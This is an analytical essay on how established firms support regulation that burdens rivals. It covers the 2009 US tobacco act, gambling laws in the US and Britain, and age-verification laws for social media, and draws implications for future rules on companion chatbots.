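Philip Morris did not get everything it asked for. In 2000 its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do all it could to kill any bill that left it open to damages claims under state law. The final Act left state product-liability law unchanged, but the company still supported it. The Act protected the company in other ways. It bars the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, and it gives tobacco companies and growers three non-voting seats on the committee that advises the agency.

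### How the Act affected competition

A Reynolds spokesman called the bill the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades", according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Lorillard called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to CBS News' *Tobacco Bill's Big Winner*. They complained that the new rules would make it harder to promote smaller brands or introduce new products.

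The advertising limits included a ban on sponsoring sports events and a requirement that many advertisements use only black text on white. Smokers already know Marlboro, so restrictions like these do most damage to unfamiliar brands. But they may also shrink the whole market. If the market falls by 10%, a company that sold half of all cigarettes needs a share of nearly 56% to sell as many as before. Barker doubted that the limits could change much, because the 1998 settlement had already closed off most advertising and the First Amendment protects much of the rest. He was largely right, as a federal appeals court struck down the ban on colour and images in 2012.

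An earlier advertising law had also helped the whole industry, though less obviously. Glantz and colleagues write that Congress banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio in 1970. Broadcasters then no longer had to air free anti-smoking messages in reply, and those messages had influenced viewers more than the advertisements had.

Premarket review is a much stronger barrier. Under the U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products*, a tobacco product is "new" if nobody sold it commercially in the United States on 15 February 2007, the day members of Congress introduced that year's version of the bill. A changed version of an old product also counts as new. The maker of a new product has two main ways to get it approved:

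- It can show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one on sale at the cut-off date, meaning that it has the same characteristics or raises no different questions of public health.
- It can submit a full application showing that sales would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has to consider the whole population, including smokers who might quit and non-smokers who might start.

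A cigarette already on sale at the cut-off date needs no review. Marlboro could therefore stay on the market without passing a test that a less harmful new product had to pass. This is a particularly strong form of raising rivals' costs, because the established product has no review costs. The equivalence route, which lets a company compare a new product with an existing one, also favours companies that already have products to compare with.

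The date kept out e-cigarettes, or vapes, after the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016. Philip Morris can hardly have planned this, because vapes had barely reached the United States in 2007. By 2024 the agency had authorised only 23 vaping products, six of them from NJOY, which Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, now owns.

The FDA's premarket review suited Philip Morris when nearly all its income came from existing cigarettes, but became a burden once Philip Morris's owner, Altria, needed approval for new products. Altria's vape and nicotine-pouch subsidiaries and those of Reynolds are now challenging the premarket rule in court, as Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports. They complain that the FDA takes years over reviews that the law requires it to finish in 180 days, while illegal Chinese products flood the market. According to the American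 Lung Association, both parent companies announced in 2025 that they would sell some products without authorisation.

The flavour ban covered strawberry, chocolate, clove and other "characterizing" flavours in cigarettes but spared menthol. Fruit and sweet cigarettes sold little, while menthol accounted for roughly a quarter of the market and about 70% of the cigarettes that African Americans smoked. Philip Morris's rival Lorillard, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, may have gained most from the exemption because its main brand was the menthol cigarette Newport. The ban most clearly hurt Indonesian makers of clove cigarettes. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization, whose appeals body ruled in 2012 that the United States had treated Indonesian clove cigarettes less favourably than domestic menthol cigarettes.

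### Graphic warnings and menthol after 2009

The Act required large pictorial warnings on cigarette packs, but seventeen years later American packs still carry none. The FDA published a set in 2011, Reynolds, Lorillard and other companies sued, and an appeals court struck down the images the next year. Philip Morris did not join that suit, but it did challenge the replacement set the FDA issued in 2020. In January 2025 a Texas judge postponed the new warnings, and an appeals court upheld the order on 18 August 2026, according to Tobacco Law Blog.

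Menthol cigarettes stayed legal for different reasons. The U.S. Code explicitly preserves the FDA's power to act on menthol, and the agency proposed a ban in 2022. Altria opposed it, although its subsidiary Philip Morris had backed the law that gave the FDA this power. Reynolds, which had bought Lorillard and its Newport brand in 2015, also opposed the ban. The Biden administration delayed its decision past the 2024 election, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

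### State vape registries

The cigarette makers have also promoted state laws based on premarket review. These laws create registries, or directories, of the vapes that shops may sell, generally those with FDA authorisation or pending applications. Alabama and Oklahoma passed the first in 2021. Mississippi became the eleventh state to pass one in March 2025, after votes of 120–0 and 48–0 (McDonald, 2025, *Mississippi Governor Signs PMTA Registry Bill Into Law*). Pennsylvania was the fourteenth (CSP Daily News, 2026). When its law took effect in October 2026, one shop owner went from selling about 500 products to 20 overnight (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026, *A new Pa. law restricts vape products*).

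Health groups do not make the moral case for these laws. The American Heart Association's *AHA Policy Implementation & Outcome Evaluation Report* (2026) describes large tobacco companies' support for registries as a strategy to protect market share. In a comment to the Vermont legislature, Zuk (2026) wrote that Reynolds, Altria and the vape maker Juul had introduced and supported such bills to cut out competitors, particularly makers of disposable vapes. These are accusations from opponents, but the companies lobby openly. In Filter's *PMTA Registry Bills, Which Ban Flavored Vapes, Are Spreading*, an Altria spokesman defended Virginia's bill as "common sense" that protects law-abiding sellers.

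This looks more like the covert mode, in which companies make the moral argument themselves. Mississippi's unanimous votes suggest that legislators may accept that argument even if the best-known campaigners reject it.

Early results are poor for public health. Researchers at the CDC Foundation, a health charity, found no sustained fall in sales of flavoured vapes under the laws in Alabama, Oklahoma and Louisiana (*New Study Finds E-Cigarette Directory Laws Did Not Lead to Sustained Reductions*, 2026). Newer laws with stricter enforcement may do better. Meanwhile, a Reynolds subsidiary has been promoting fruit-flavoured vape pods with colourful, scented mailers, according to Lim's *Vape critics accuse RJ Reynolds of marketing to kids* (2026).

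### Did the Act reduce smoking anyway?

Supporters of the Act can point to youth smoking, which fell faster after it passed in 2009. In the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 19.5% in 2009, or about 5% a year, and then to 3.8% in 2021, or about 13% a year.

It is hard to say how much of the faster decline came from the Act, because it applied to the whole country at once and left no states without it to compare. Congress had also raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in 2009, and many teenagers took up vaping instead of smoking. By 2019, more than a quarter of high-school students vaped. In December 2019, Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, which the Act had forbidden the FDA to do.

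There is more direct evidence for the FDA's anti-smoking advertisements, which the Act funds through fees on tobacco companies. An evaluation funded by the agency estimated that they kept up to 587,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016.

Weiss thinks the law has done much less good than it should have, because the FDA has kept less harmful alternatives from adult smokers. He blames the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups, which he says have captured the agency. Weiss spent over a decade at NJOY as a lawyer and executive, so he has a professional stake in the argument, but the harm he describes is real if vapes replace cigarettes. A slower review prevents some teenagers from vaping, but it also means some adults continue to smoke.

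On this evidence, the Act is at most what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. Philip Morris helped write a law that protected its position, but the public was probably still better off than with no federal regulation.

### What this predicts for chatbots

A law could require companies to prove that a companion chatbot is safe before they release it. The tobacco case suggests that established companies would accept such a law most readily if it exempted the products they already sold. They would bargain over the exemption's cut-off date, which changes make a product "new", and whether they could get an update approved by comparing it with an approved version. A start-up would have no approved version to use for comparison, and might run out of money while waiting for approval.

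However, an exemption for existing products would be worth much less to a chatbot company than it was to Philip Morris. People still buy the same Marlboros that were sold in 2007, but few would choose a chatbot that had not changed for two years. Large AI companies would soon need approval for their own new models, as Altria now does for its vapes. They would therefore probably prefer a duty to assess risks, the kind at issue in California in 2026, to a duty to get a regulator's permission, because they could complete the assessments without delaying a release. If they supported full premarket approval with no exemption for existing products and no easier route for updates, a wish to keep out competitors would be a much weaker explanation for their support.

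Illegal vapes also show that requiring approval protects established companies only if someone enforces the requirement. Developers abroad can offer AI companions online, and users can run freely downloadable models on their own computers. If unapproved chatbots became popular, the approved companies would probably ask for something like a vape registry, with app stores instead of shops removing unlisted products.

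## Gambling: bans with exemptions and limits on machine design

Legislators have banned some gambling products and restricted the design of others, sometimes when the games were nearly identical. In 2006 the US Congress banned payments for unlawful online gambling but exempted several domestic businesses. More recently, at the urging of tribes and licensed casino companies, American states have banned "sweepstakes casinos", websites that offer slot machines played with virtual coins. Britain instead let betting shops keep their roulette machines but cut the maximum bet from £100 to £2.

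### The exemptions in the 2006 Act

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act relies on other federal and state laws to define which online bets are unlawful. It forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for those bets and requires banks and card companies to block the payments. *UIGEA 2006 Fact Sheet* (2012), a defence of the Act by the anti-gambling group Stop Predatory Gambling, explains that most operators were offshore and out of reach of American police.

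The definitions in OpenJurist's *31 U.S.C. § 5362* exempt several activities:

- bets on horse races that an earlier racing law allows;
- bets made entirely within one state, if the state authorises them and requires age and location checks, and similar bets on tribal lands;
- fantasy sports, in which people pick imaginary teams of real athletes, if the prizes are fixed in advance and the results depend on statistics from several real events;
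- trades on exchanges registered under the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law on futures markets.

Racing industry lobbyists worked closely with the bill's sponsors to get an exemption, according to *House approves Internet bet ban; racing exempted* (Hegarty, 2006). Most supporters told the House that online gambling put families in financial and moral danger. Shelley Berkley, a Democrat from Nevada, said she was "absolutely flabbergasted by the righteous indignation" and proposed removing the exemptions for racing and online lottery tickets. The House rejected her proposal by 297 votes to 114 and passed the bill by 317 to 93.

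Other incumbents opposed the ban. Hegarty reports that the American Gaming Association, which represents casinos, had consistently fought such bills because they would make it harder for Nevada casinos to go online. The bill became law mainly because of one politician's ambition. Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist hoped to run for president as a conservative, and he attached the ban to a port-security bill on the last night before Congress adjourned (Batt, 2021, *Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment*).

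The fantasy sports exemption had the largest effect, but there is little sign that anyone planned that effect. For *The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act and the Exemption for Fantasy Sports*, Holden (2018) searched the papers of Richard Bryan, the Nevada senator who first proposed the exemption in 1998. He found an email about an exemption endorsed by the baseball players' union and by newspaper and magazine publishers, but little evidence for the common belief that the National Football League was behind it. He suggests that the drafters may have been trying to answer free-speech objections to the bill.

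Bryan's version covered only games that were free or charged a minimal administrative fee, but the final Act contains no such limit. Fantasy contests then usually lasted a whole season. At a 1999 hearing, Senator Jon Kyl asked the players' union whether shorter ones would be easier to rig, but Holden found no answer in the record. The Justice Department objected that there was "no legitimate reason" to exempt fantasy sports or racing.

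FanDuel and DraftKings later built large businesses on fantasy contests that lasted a single day. The Act did not make these contests legal everywhere, and state attorneys general began to challenge them in 2015. But the exemption helped the two companies become new incumbents in sports betting. When the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting in 2018, they already had huge customer databases and quickly turned fantasy players into sports bettors. By September 2025 they took 71% of sports-betting revenue in the states that report it, according to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Ambitions Lead DraftKings, FanDuel Away From AGA*.

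The ban itself was less effective. Until prosecutors shut down the main poker sites in April 2011, the Act mostly removed the competitors most willing to obey it. Several large, publicly traded foreign companies left the American market, while other offshore sites carried on largely undisturbed.

### Sheldon Adelson's campaign

In 2011 the Justice Department decided that the Wire Act, a 1961 law against interstate betting, applied only to sports. This let states license online poker and casinos. Sheldon Adelson, head of the casino company Las Vegas Sands, pledged to spend "whatever it takes" on a federal ban, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2014). SBS reported that a company lawyer wrote the first draft of the Restoration of America's Wire Act, a bill to reverse the decision.

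Adelson also founded the Coalition to Stop Internet Gambling in 2013. Most of its other members were conservative groups such as Concerned Women for America, and it focused on moral arguments. Jason Chaffetz, who sponsored the bill in the House, warned about seven-year-olds gambling on iPhones (Fortune, 2015). This was close to the cooperative mode of alliance, because a casino owner supported groups that made the moral case.

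It's not clear that Adelson expected to profit. The Forward's *Sheldon Adelson Uses Political Muscle* quotes an analyst who thought online gambling would hardly affect Sands, which earned most of its money abroad, though a ban could hurt American rivals that were counting on online revenue. Adelson said online gambling could addict children and damage existing casinos. He could have been a sincere moral campaigner, a businessman weakening his competitors, or both.

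Sands showed a more direct commercial interest in Pennsylvania in 2017. According to BloombergQuint's *Adelson-Backed Lobbying Against Web Gaming Makes Sessions Fold* (2017), it was spending almost $2 million on advertising against slot machines in bars and airports, which its lobbyist said would be "very detrimental to the casino industry". The coalition was spending $200,000 a year on lobbying, but that figure understates spending on the campaign against online gambling because it leaves out Sands' own lobbyists and any advertising.

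Adelson's opponents were also represented in public by a sympathetic group. The Poker Players Alliance spoke for people who wanted to play online, but most of its money came from the gambling industry, according to Slate's *The Big Gamble* (2014).

The Adelson-backed bill never left committee. The 2006 Act had mostly hit foreign companies, whereas this bill threatened businesses that states had already licensed. New Jersey's online gambling industry grew to $300 million in the following years, according to International Policy Digest's *The Lobbyists’ Secret War behind Gambling Legalization in the United States*, and Atlantic City's struggling casinos had come to rely on it for new income.

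### California's ban on sweepstakes casinos

A sweepstakes casino sells "gold coins" that have no cash value and adds "sweepstakes coins" as a bonus. Players can bet the sweepstakes coins and exchange their winnings for cash. The companies argue that this isn't gambling, because nobody can buy the sweepstakes coins directly and players can also request them free by post. Sweepstakes casinos made $3.1 billion in 2022, and analysts expected more than $8 billion in 2024, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Gambling* (2025). Nearly a fifth of their American revenue came from California.

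California voters had given tribes exclusive rights to run casino games such as slot machines in the state, and the tribes told legislators that the websites were eroding those rights (inewsource, 2025). The Yuhaaviatam of San Manuel Nation and two tribal associations sponsored Assembly Bill 831, which banned any online game that combined two currencies with casino-style play. The American Gaming Association, the slot-machine maker Light & Wonder and the Sports Betting Alliance, whose members include DraftKings and FanDuel, supported the bill. So did two anti-gambling groups and several sheriffs and prosecutors.

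The moral case was that foreign companies offered slot machines without age checks, background checks or help for problem gamblers. These concerns are reasonable, but neither Senate committee's analysis includes an estimate of how many Californians the games had harmed. The tribes' regulated casinos offer similar games, and the tribes argued openly for their exclusive rights as well as for consumer protection.

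VGW, a leading operator, asked for regulation instead of a ban. It offered to pay taxes and cited a projection that California could collect $149 million a year in sales tax. New Jersey legislators had considered a similar arrangement. Their bill would have put sweepstakes casinos under the same rules as licensed ones, but they turned it into a ban.

VGW also found a tribal partner, the Kletsel Dehe Wintun Nation. The head of the tribe's development authority argued, "Rural tribes deserve the same opportunities as everyone else" (DiNitto, *Non-Gaming Tribes Vow To Keep Fighting As AB 831 Nears Goal Line*). Tribes with and without large casinos could both appeal to fairness, but the bill divided them because they stood to lose different things.

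The industry's suppliers did better than the sweepstakes operators, whose games California banned. Under the July version of the bill, payment processors, advertisers and software suppliers faced up to a year in jail for supporting the games, even unknowingly. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety asked in *Gambling* (2025) whether the crime should require knowledge, and payment companies also objected to the clause. In the version that passed, the clause covered only those who "knowingly and willfully" gave support, according to Sweepsy's *California Legislature Passes Sweeps Casinos Ban* (2025). No legislator voted against the bill, and Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025.

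Other states have followed. Oklahoma's legislature overrode its governor's veto to pass a ban that took effect on 1 November 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Oklahoma's Sweepstakes Casino Ban Takes Effect on 1 November*). Wyoming would be the fifteenth state with a ban if it passes a pending bill (Chaffin, 2026, *Wyoming Eyes Sweepstakes Casino Ban*). Pennsylvania's bill, however, died on 30 November without a hearing (ReadWrite, 2026, *Pennsylvania's sweepstakes casino ban dies without a hearing*).

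### Bookmakers and prediction markets

Four months after the Sports Betting Alliance backed California's ban, DraftKings and FanDuel were preparing to enter the state without a state gambling licence. They planned to launch prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a team winning a match. Federal regulators oversee these markets, so the companies could offer them in states that had not legalised sports betting, including California, Texas and Georgia.

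The two companies had already tried to enter California in 2022, when they led an expensive campaign for a ballot measure to legalise online sports betting there. The tribes promoted a rival measure, and voters rejected both (Joseph, 2026, *Will prediction markets spark new war with casino tribes?*).

The American Gaming Association saw prediction markets as a way around state law and planned to exclude companies that offered them. DraftKings and FanDuel resigned from it in November 2025 (Regulatory Oversight's *Two Sports Betting Operators Leave AGA Over Prediction Markets Stance*, 2025). FanDuel also gave up its Nevada licence and DraftKings withdrew its applications there, according to Bloomberg's *FanDuel, DraftKings Leave Nevada Over Predictions Markets Bets* (2025). Both companies had supported a ban on one kind of unlicensed gambling, but they were now offering prediction markets,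 which Nevada's regulator also considered unlicensed gambling.

In a suit brought by tribes, a federal court held on 10 November 2025 that the 2006 Act's exemption for registered exchanges covered sports contracts on Kalshi, a leading prediction market. Courts have since disagreed about how far states can regulate such markets, according to Arnold & Porter's *Prediction Markets at a Crossroads* (2026). In October 2026 the National Football League supported New Jersey's request for the Supreme Court to take up the question.

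The campaign against prediction markets again combines financial interests with moral concerns. Tribes fear losing billions of dollars in casino income. At a Senate hearing on tribal affairs in August 2026, Harry Levant, a recovering gambling addict who had stolen $2 million from his legal clients, warned that betting by phone makes it easier to become addicted (Walker, 2026, *Prediction markets could cost tribes, states billions in gaming income*). His argument would apply equally to the licensed betting apps that DraftKings and FanDuel already run.

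### Britain's £2 limit

Fixed-odds betting terminals are touch-screen machines that British betting shops used mainly for roulette. Until April 2019 a customer could bet £100 every 20 seconds. The machines earned £1.82 billion a year, more than half of the shops' revenue, according to The Independent's *MPs who defended betting machines in Commons debate have received thousands*.

At that speed a customer could make 180 bets an hour and stake £18,000. Roulette with a single zero keeps 1/37 of all stakes on average, so the expected loss was about £486 an hour. A £2 maximum bet reduces the total staked per hour to £360 and the expected loss to just under £10.

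Derek Webb, a former poker player who had made a fortune from a casino card game, financed the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which demanded the £2 limit. A London mayor, the Local Government Association and the Centre for Social Justice think tank also demanded it, as did a cross-party group of MPs that received funding from the arcade trade body Bacta, the Hippodrome Casino and the machine maker Novomatic. Arcade machines already had a £2 limit, so the new rule would cost arcades nothing and remove an advantage held by betting shops.

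The bookmakers complained about this funding, and Parliament's standards commissioner found that a report by the group had broken transparency rules (Racing Post's *Standards commissioner finds MPs in breach of rules over FOBT report*). The Campaign for Fairer Gambling replied in *Parliamentarians* that the funders wanted to protect gambling's reputation. The bookmakers had themselves given gifts worth thousands of pounds to MPs who defended the machines.

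The bookmakers' trade body warned that the £2 limit could close more than 4,000 shops and eliminate 21,000 jobs. One forecast put the revenue loss to Ladbrokes Coral, which owned two of the largest chains, at £449 million in 2018. Betting shops' takings from machines fell by roughly a third in the first year after the cut, and William Hill announced that it would close about 700 shops. The number of betting shops in Britain fell from about 8,300 in March 2019 to just under 6,000 five years later. This was a smaller drop than the trade body had warned of, and the pandemic and the move to online betting caused some of the closures.

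Takings fell by much less than one might expect from the roulette calculation. Most customers had never bet close to £100, and many switched to slot-style games on the same machines. The rule limited the size of each bet but not how often people could bet, so those games could accept £2 every 2.5 seconds, or £2,880 an hour, eight times as much as roulette under the new limit.

### Why the number was hard to weaken

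The bookmakers could not easily weaken the £2 limit unnoticed. The government consulted on maximum stakes between £2 and £50, and the Gambling Commission, the regulator, advised a limit of £30 or less for roulette. If ministers had chosen £30, newspaper readers would have understood that the campaigners had lost. By contrast, the fee limit disappeared from the American exemption for fantasy sports with little public argument, although it would have stopped daily fantasy contests from growing into a large business.

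A delay was easier to obtain. The government planned to introduce the limit in October 2019, but brought the date forward to April after the sports minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned in protest at the delay.

The rule was also easy to enforce. An inspector can walk into a licensed shop and try to bet £3. The inspector does not have to prove that a customer was harmed or that a company knew what it was doing, as prosecutors must when they charge a supplier under California's ban. A default time limit for chatbots would be similarly easy to check, though much weaker if users could switch it off.

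Companies can still move customers to products that a numerical limit does not cover. Within days of the cut, Paddy Power and Betfred introduced new roulette-like games in their shops with far higher stakes, then withdrew them after the Gambling Commission intervened. Online slots were a larger gap. They had no legal maximum stake until 2025, so for six years bookmakers could lawfully offer bigger bets online than on the machines in their shops. Britain then set a maximum of £5, or £2 for people aged 18 to 24.

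## Social media: shifting the duty to check ages onto rivals

Large internet companies have supported several child-protection laws that burden other businesses more than their own. In 2017 Facebook endorsed a bill on online sex trafficking that alarmed the operators of smaller websites. Its parent company, Meta, now campaigns for laws that would make Apple and Google check children's ages. Australia instead made social media platforms enforce a ban on accounts for under-16s. American states have less freedom to do the same, because the First Amendment protects children's right to read online as well as companies' right to publish.

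### Facebook and the 2018 sex-trafficking law

Since 1996 a federal law known as Section 230 has protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2017 senators proposed an exception that would let victims of sex trafficking sue websites that knowingly supported trafficking, and let state attorneys general act against those sites. Kang reported in *In Reversal, Tech Giants Back Sex Trafficking Bill* that the big internet companies fought the bill for months, warning of many lawsuits over their users' actions.

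The internet companies gave way that November, when the Internet Association, which lobbied for Facebook, Google and Amazon among others, endorsed the bill after some technical changes. As The Hill's *Facebook backs Senate sex trafficking bill* points out, lawmakers had just spent two days grilling Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian disinformation, so the companies had good reason to want goodwill in Congress. Disney, Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard already supported the bill, according to C-Fam, a conservative campaign group. These companies depended much less on users' posts.

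Smaller companies kept opposing the sex trafficking bill. Politico's *Senate Passes Sex Trafficking Bill in Defeat for Weakened Tech Industry* describes Engine, which represents start-ups, and the trade association NetChoice "scrambling to halt or water down" the bill while Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, championed it. *Will Sheryl Sandberg And Facebook Help Small Websites Threatened By SESTA?* (2017), on the technology blog Techdirt, argued that small sites, unlike Facebook and Google, could not handle the legal fallout.

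Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, hired its first lobbyists, five in all, while the Senate bill was pending, according to The Next Web (2018). Congress passed the final version, the Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), in March 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that anyone who ran a website to promote or facilitate prostitution now faced up to ten years in prison. Craigslist closed its American personal ads the same week. In a statement quoted by KQED, it said that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not take the risk.

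Less than six weeks later, Facebook announced a dating service, entering the market just as an established competitor left. There is no public evidence that the dating service influenced Facebook's position on the law, although the timing fits a strategy of raising rivals' costs. Some evidence points to a different motive. Techdirt's *Facebook's Policy Team Steamrolled On FOSTA By Sheryl Sandberg's Personal Priorities* (2018) quotes reporting that Facebook's policy team argued against the law. Sandberg overruled them after women in Washington lobbied her personally, and some staff wondered whether she was putting her own politics ahead of the company's interests.

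### Making app stores check ages

Meta's campaign on age checks fits the commercial explanation better. In 2023, it began calling for app stores to get parents' approval before children download apps. A Morning Consult poll commissioned by Meta found that 79% of parents wanted to approve downloads. Fortune (2023) noted that Apple and Google already offered parental controls, though not in the form Meta wanted. State attorneys general instead suggested that Meta itself ask children for photos of their student IDs.

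Utah passed the first app-store age law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. These laws require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Utah's law also protects developers that rely in good faith on age data from the store. Meta therefore gets the data free, along with a legal defence if it is wrong, while Apple and Google pay for the checks and are responsible for mistakes. Meta, Snap and X supported all three laws, according to Pluribus News' *Google, Meta back California's Digital Age Assurance Act*.

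There is a reasonable public case for checking ages at the app store. For a teenager with 40 apps, one check is less trouble than 40, and fewer companies hold copies of identity documents. Apple objected that the store would have to collect sensitive data from every customer, including those who only wanted a weather app. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, phoned the governor of Texas and unsuccessfully asked for changes or a veto. Store checks also miss children who open Instagram or TikTok in a web browser.

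Meta organised support for these laws partly by founding the Coalition for Competitive Mobile Experience with Spotify and Match Group, which owns Tinder. The coalition wants app stores to be legally responsible for checking ages, and it supports antitrust action against Apple and Google (MacRumors, *Meta, Spotify, and Match Launch Coalition Against Apple and Google*, 2025). Its members had resented the stores' power for years, and child safety gave them another argument against it.

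The other was less open. The Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups, wrote the model bill that the app-store laws draw on. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing three people familiar with the funding, that Meta was helping to fund the Alliance. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification* repeats this report and adds that the Alliance's publications attack Apple's age checks as "ineffective". Its headline indicates that Apple funded lobbying on the other side. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called the way Meta and Google were blaming each other "shameless" in *Age Verification Battle Splinters Industry Groups, Prompts Covert Advocacy Group Funding* (2025).

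If the report is right, this is Smith and Yandle's cooperative mode, in which a company pays a group that makes the moral case. The campaigners may still have been sincere. Alexander, in *Apple and Google’s Age Signals are a HUGE Win*, writes as a child-safety advocate who had wanted such checks for years. She treats the tools that Apple and Google built to comply with the new laws as proof that the Alliance had been right about what app stores could do. Meta's money may have helped the movement grow, but some campaigners still want platforms such as Meta's to check ages too. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, calls for a "double layer of protection", with checks by both the app store and the platform.

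### California's signal from the device

California chose a cheaper method in October 2025 with its Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect in January 2027. Whoever sets up a phone or computer account for a child enters the child's age or date of birth, and nobody has to show identification. The operating system converts this into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. According to TechNadu's *California Bill Seeking to Ban Social Media Accounts for Under-16s*, apps request the bracket when the user downloads and launches them.

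Google and Meta backed the bill. Google makes the Android operating system and runs an app store, so Utah's model would have burdened it heavily, but asking for a birthday during set-up takes little work. Meta got its main wish, which was for another company to have to provide age information. The agreement sacrificed accuracy, because the system fails if a parent enters a false age or a child sets up the device alone.

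Under the law, a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age bracket, so it can no longer claim ignorance. Many child-protection laws apply only to companies that know a user is a minor. The signal could therefore strengthen other laws, including those on chatbots, even though the law that created it requires little. Meta has kept asking for more, and Fortune (2026) still listed it in September among the companies arguing that app stores should verify ages.

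### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia's parliament passed its minimum-age law in November 2024, and the ban began on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The law does not punish children or parents, and it puts no duty on app stores.

The government at first promised to exempt YouTube because of its value for education. Meta, TikTok and Snap complained that YouTube offered much the same short videos and recommendations as they did, and TikTok called the exemption a "sweetheart deal". They had a commercial reason to object, since teenagers who lost TikTok could have moved to YouTube. The online safety regulator, eSafety, independently advised the minister to drop the exemption. Children most often named YouTube when researchers asked where they had last seen something harmful. The government dropped the exemption in July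 2025.

This is an unusual result for a carve-out. Horse racing kept its exemption from the American gambling law of 2006 despite objections in the House. YouTube's competitors, however, were as large and well-connected as YouTube, and the regulator supported them. Their success left them subject to the ban, but Google now had to comply too.

The first figures looked impressive. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), but many children had several accounts and some of the accounts were dormant. Surveys give a better idea of what changed:

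| Survey | Before the ban | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parents: child has an account (early 2026) | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Under-16s: have an account (March 2026) | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Under-16s: use social media, with or without an account (March 2026) | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The parents reported a much larger fall than the children did. Some parents may not know what their children are doing, and eSafety found that parents had become less aware of social media use among some groups, particularly girls and children aged 10 to 12. The children's answers come from an ongoing two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families. The ban covers only accounts, so children can still lawfully watch videos without logging in, which helps explain why use fell by less than account ownership. One benefit was that the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to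 36.3%.

A smaller survey suggests that little changed later in the year. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 105 of the 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 whom researchers surveyed in July 2026 had kept or created at least one account. Only 60 had received an age-verification request. The group's daily use was similar to that of a group the researchers had surveyed in 2024. The sample is too small to give a national figure, but the results are consistent with the regulator's study.

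Weak checks by the platforms seem to be the main reason some children still have accounts. Two-thirds of the parents whose children still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not asked the child to verify their age. The regulator also found that some platforms let children repeat the same test until it classed them as over 16, and prompted users who had already given an age under 16 to try it. A platform loses users when its age check works, so it has little commercial reason to improve the check until a penalty seems likely.

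Penalties have been slow. In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). Meta takes in that much revenue in a few hours. By October eSafety was still preparing its court case (Stanciuc 2026, *Social media ban*).

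The wording of the law is partly responsible. Requiring "reasonable steps" lets companies choose a method, but it also gives them a lot to dispute. To win in court, eSafety has to show which steps each platform could have taken, how well they would have worked, what they would have cost and which ones the platform took. That is much harder than checking Britain's £2 limit on betting machines.

In March 2026 Australia also tied its definition of a restricted platform more closely to addictive and otherwise harmful design features. This brings the ban somewhat closer to a design-based rule, because a service might escape it by removing those features. None of the ten platforms that eSafety was watching had removed them.

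### What American courts allow

NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged child-safety laws across the United States. One of its most important cases concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022. The Code required online services likely to attract children to assess whether their designs could harm them, for example by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. Companies also had to estimate users' ages or give everyone privacy settings suitable for children.

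A federal judge blocked the Code in September 2023, before it took effect. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept the block on the risk assessments because the requirement made companies judge which content might harm children and act on that judgment. It sent the other provisions back for closer analysis, and in March 2025 the judge blocked the entire Code again. California amended the Code in 2026. A legislature that wants to require risk assessments from chatbot companies has to consider the same objection, particularly if the assessments cover what the chatbot says and not just how it works.

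Courts have split on laws that restrict children's access to social media. In 2025 federal judges struck down Arkansas and Ohio laws that required a parent's consent for accounts, but appeals courts let Mississippi and Florida enforce their restrictions while litigation continued. Laws requiring age checks for pornography are more legally secure, since the Supreme Court upheld Texas's in June 2025.

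California's limits on personalised feeds have so far survived in court. Under a 2024 law, SB 976, a platform that knows a user is a minor needs a parent's consent to show them a feed based on their personal data or past behaviour. Platforms must also let parents limit time on such feeds, with a default of one hour a day. NetChoice sued, and Judge Edward Davila blocked the law's default limits on night-time access and notifications and a duty to publish certain information, but left the feed rules in force. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit also left the feed rules in force, but blocked a rule on hiding the number of "likes". It held that NetChoice could not argue about each company's feed on its members' behalf, because every algorithm works differently.

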